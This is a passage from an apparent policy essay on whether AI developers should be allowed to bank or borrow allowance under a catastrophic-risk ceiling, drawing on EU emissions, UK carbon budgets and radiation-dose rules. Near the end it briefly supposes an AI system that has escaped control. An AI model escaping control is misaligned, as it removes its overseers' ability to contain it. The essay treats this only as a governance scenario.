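- If the surplus is between 833 and 1,096 million, the EU withholds the amount above 833 million.
- If it is below 400 million, the EU releases 100 million from the reserve.

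Since 2023, the EU has also invalidated any allowances in the reserve above 400 million. The surplus at the end of 2025 was 1,023 million allowances, so the EU is withholding 190 million between September 2026 and August 2027.

The surplus of EU emissions allowances has shrunk slowly. By 2019 it was only 29 percent below its 2013 peak, according to *Review of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve*. At the end of 2025 it still equaled about a year of emissions from power stations and factories.

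The EU is now weakening this fix as well. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances. Governments and the European Parliament agreed in October to keep the cancellations but raise the threshold above which allowances in the reserve are cancelled from 400 million to 700 million (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*). Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, but the governments still had to adopt it formally (Adnkronos, *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*). The reserve could then keep up to 300 million more allowances for later use.

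### Britain's carbon budgets

The United Kingdom's Climate Change Act sets a legal limit on emissions, or budget, for each five-year period. According to the official notes on Section 17 of the Act, ministers may carry any part of a surplus into the next budget after taking advice from an independent committee. They may also borrow up to 1 percent of the next budget, and the amount borrowed is subtracted from that budget.

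Between 2018 and 2022, Britain emitted 391 million tonnes less than its budget of 2,544 million. Ministers could have carried the whole surplus forward, which would have increased the next budget by about a fifth. They could have borrowed at most about a twentieth of that amount from the next budget.

The Climate Change Committee's *Future emissions targets must not be loosened* (2024) advised the UK against carrying forward any of its surplus emissions allowance, partly because most of it came from outside causes. Gabbatiss (2024), in *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses ‘surplus’*, attributes about half of the surplus to a tighter than expected EU cap and most of the rest to a weak economy and the pandemic. Parliament had allowed surpluses to be carried forward to reward early action, but early action had not produced most of this one, and carrying it forward would have let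 emissions rise by as much as 15 percent from 2022 levels. The committee also noted that it had always assumed no surplus would be carried forward when it recommended budgets.

In 2019 the government carried 88 million tonnes forward against the committee's advice, though it later said it would not use them. In May 2024 it followed the advice, as the UK government's *UK overachieves another carbon emissions target and rejects rollover* announced. The safeguard worked, but only because ministers chose to comply.

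### Radiation doses averaged over five years

Workplace radiation limits are closer to an AI risk ceiling, because they exist mainly to limit the chance of developing cancer later. According to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average limit of 20 millisieverts a year over a defined five-year period, with no more than 50 in any single year. A worker who receives 50 in one year can receive at most 50 over the other four. This allows both saving and borrowing, but only within the five-year period and up to the single-year maximum.

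Averaging over defined periods leaves a gap, because a worker could receive 50 millisieverts in the last year of one period and another 50 in the first year of the next. The European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) went further than the recommendation by dropping five-year averaging except in special circumstances. Where a national authority does authorise a higher dose, the average annual dose over any five consecutive years must stay within 20 millisieverts, which closes this gap.

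A similar rule for the first five years of the running example would cap the total hazard at 4.1 percent and the hazard in any one year at about 2 percent.

### Why a catastrophe is different

Instruments can measure emissions and radiation doses, but a developer's unused risk is only the difference between a ceiling and an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Such errors would credit developers with allowance they had not saved. Suppose a developer's actual hazard equals the ceiling every year, and the estimates are unbiased and fall within a factor of ten of the truth 95 percent of the time. The estimate would fall below the ceiling in half of all years, and in those years it would show a false saving averaging 52 percent of the ceiling. If the estimates fell within a factor of two equally often, the average false saving would still be 23 percent.

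If assessors underestimate risk, a developer would save allowance it had already used, then use it to take more risk later. Suppose the ceiling is 1 percent in year 1 and 0.9 percent in year 2, and assessors put the risk at half its true level each year. If they report 0.5 percent in year 1, the true risk is 1 percent, so the developer appears to have 0.5 percent left when it has none. If it then uses all the allowance available in year 2, its true risk that year would be 1.8 percent without banking and 2.8 percent with it.

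A surplus can also be real but unearned, as the European and British ones mostly were. A regulator who is unsure how dangerous AI is may start with a generous ceiling. If the danger is as low as the typical AI researcher thinks, developers might begin far below 1 percent a year and bank most of their allowance without any extra safety work. They could then use this reserve once their systems became more dangerous, when the falling ceiling was supposed to restrain them.

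The amount developers can save also matters. Developers who used half of each ceiling for ten years would have enough saved to incur a hazard of 3.6 percent in year 11, when the ceiling is 0.35 percent. The total would still be within 0.10, but one large gamble is worse than the same risk spread over many years, because a near miss or a bad test result can lead developers to stop before they have incurred all of the risk. A single gamble gives them fewer chances to stop, and it may depend on one estimate that nobody has had time to check.

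American power companies used up their saved emission allowances gradually because they had no reason to hurry. AI developers in a race might all use theirs in the same year, when a breakthrough made speed most valuable. Since the ceiling covers all developers together, their combined risk would then peak at the worst time.

Borrowing is also hard to enforce. A power company that runs short of allowances pays a fine, which was $3,152 per ton in 2006, but nobody could fine a developer whose borrowed risk led to human extinction. If no catastrophe happens, repaying the borrowed risk would mean shutting down profitable systems, and people would have little reason to do that to make up for a risk that did no harm.

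Developers usually have less need to borrow than it seems, because waiting can make an activity safer. Under the assumptions of Gan's model, protection multiplies by about 2.8 a year. If capability stayed constant, an activity with a hazard of 0.9 percent now would have a hazard of about 0.3 percent a year later. Borrowing would let a developer go ahead now, while the hazard is highest. Ellerman and colleagues found that borrowers in the sulphur dioxide market repaid loans of allowances with interest. Those lenders could refuse a bad deal, but the people put at risk by an AI developer's borrowing might have no say in it.

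### Comparing the rules

There are options besides unlimited banking and no banking. The table applies five rules to the same case, in which developers use half of each year's ceiling for the first five years, use as much as the rule allows in year 6, and use the full ceiling each year after that. The scheduled ceiling for year 6 is 0.59 percent.

| Rule | Highest hazard permitted in year 6 | Chance that the catastrophe ever happens |
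|---|---|---|
| No carry-over | 0.59% | 7.6% |
| Bank capped at half the current ceiling | 0.89% | 7.9% |
| Savings expire after two years | 1.28% | 8.3% |
| Savings lose half their value | 1.61% | 8.6% |
| Unlimited banking | 2.64% | 9.5% |

If unused allowance cannot be carried over, false savings and lucky surpluses disappear at the end of the year. This rule is also the easiest to administer, because nobody has to track past estimates. However, developers lose the incentive to do better than the ceiling. They might also rush to use up their allowance in December, though monthly ceilings would leave them much less to use.

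A cap on saved allowance keeps some of the incentive that saving creates and gives developers room for a year that turns out slightly worse than planned. The regulator should set the cap at the start. The EU let a surplus build up first, then spent years shrinking it and negotiating with companies that wanted to keep it. A cap can also come under pressure later, as the new threshold of 700 million shows.

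Discounting saved allowance is simpler still. If each saved unit can be used as half a unit later, developers gain by saving only when they expect allowance to be more than twice as valuable to them then. But a discount reduces real and false savings by the same proportion, and without a cap the total saved can become large.

Expiry dates prevent developers from saving allowance in the first decade, when ceilings are generous, and using it to take a large risk in the second. They also make sense because risk assessment is likely to improve, and a regulator may no longer trust an estimate made five years ago with cruder methods. The table's limit of 1.28 percent in year 6 assumes that developers must use the current year's allowance before their savings. If they could use the oldest allowance first, they would keep the newer allowance in reserve, and the limit would be 1.98 percent.

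The most demanding approach is to let developers bank only reductions that independent assessors have verified. One version would credit only savings larger than the likely error. Assessors would multiply each estimated hazard by seven, using the one-seventh margin calculated earlier for errors of a factor of ten, and credit only what remained under the ceiling. Under a 1 percent ceiling, a developer with an estimated hazard of 0.5 percent would bank nothing, and one with 0.05 percent would bank 0.65 percent.

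Assessors could also require a specific action they can check, such as deleting a dangerous model or permanently cutting the number of AI agents with access to training systems. This would exclude surpluses that came only from a generous ceiling. But the developer might have planned to retire the model anyway, so assessors would have to judge what it would have done otherwise.

Banning borrowing is the best rule. The strongest argument against a ban is that developers might need to borrow in an emergency, for example if they quickly needed a more capable system to stop one that had escaped. A government could allow for this by setting aside a small reserve within the original total that only it could release, so that developers would not decide when their own needs were urgent. A borrowing limit like Britain's 1 percent would be harmless but nearly useless, because in the running example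 it would let developers exceed the first-year ceiling by only 0.009 percentage points.

The evidence favours not letting developers save unused allowance at first. The American emissions bank worked because officials could count every ton and because the banked allowances came largely from real cuts. Neither condition holds for AI risk yet. If assessors learn to estimate risk within a factor of two or so, it would be reasonable to let developers bank a small amount of verified reductions that expires after a year or two, with a fixed maximum for any single year. Until then, unused allowance would lapse, leaving total risk lower than the schedule permits.
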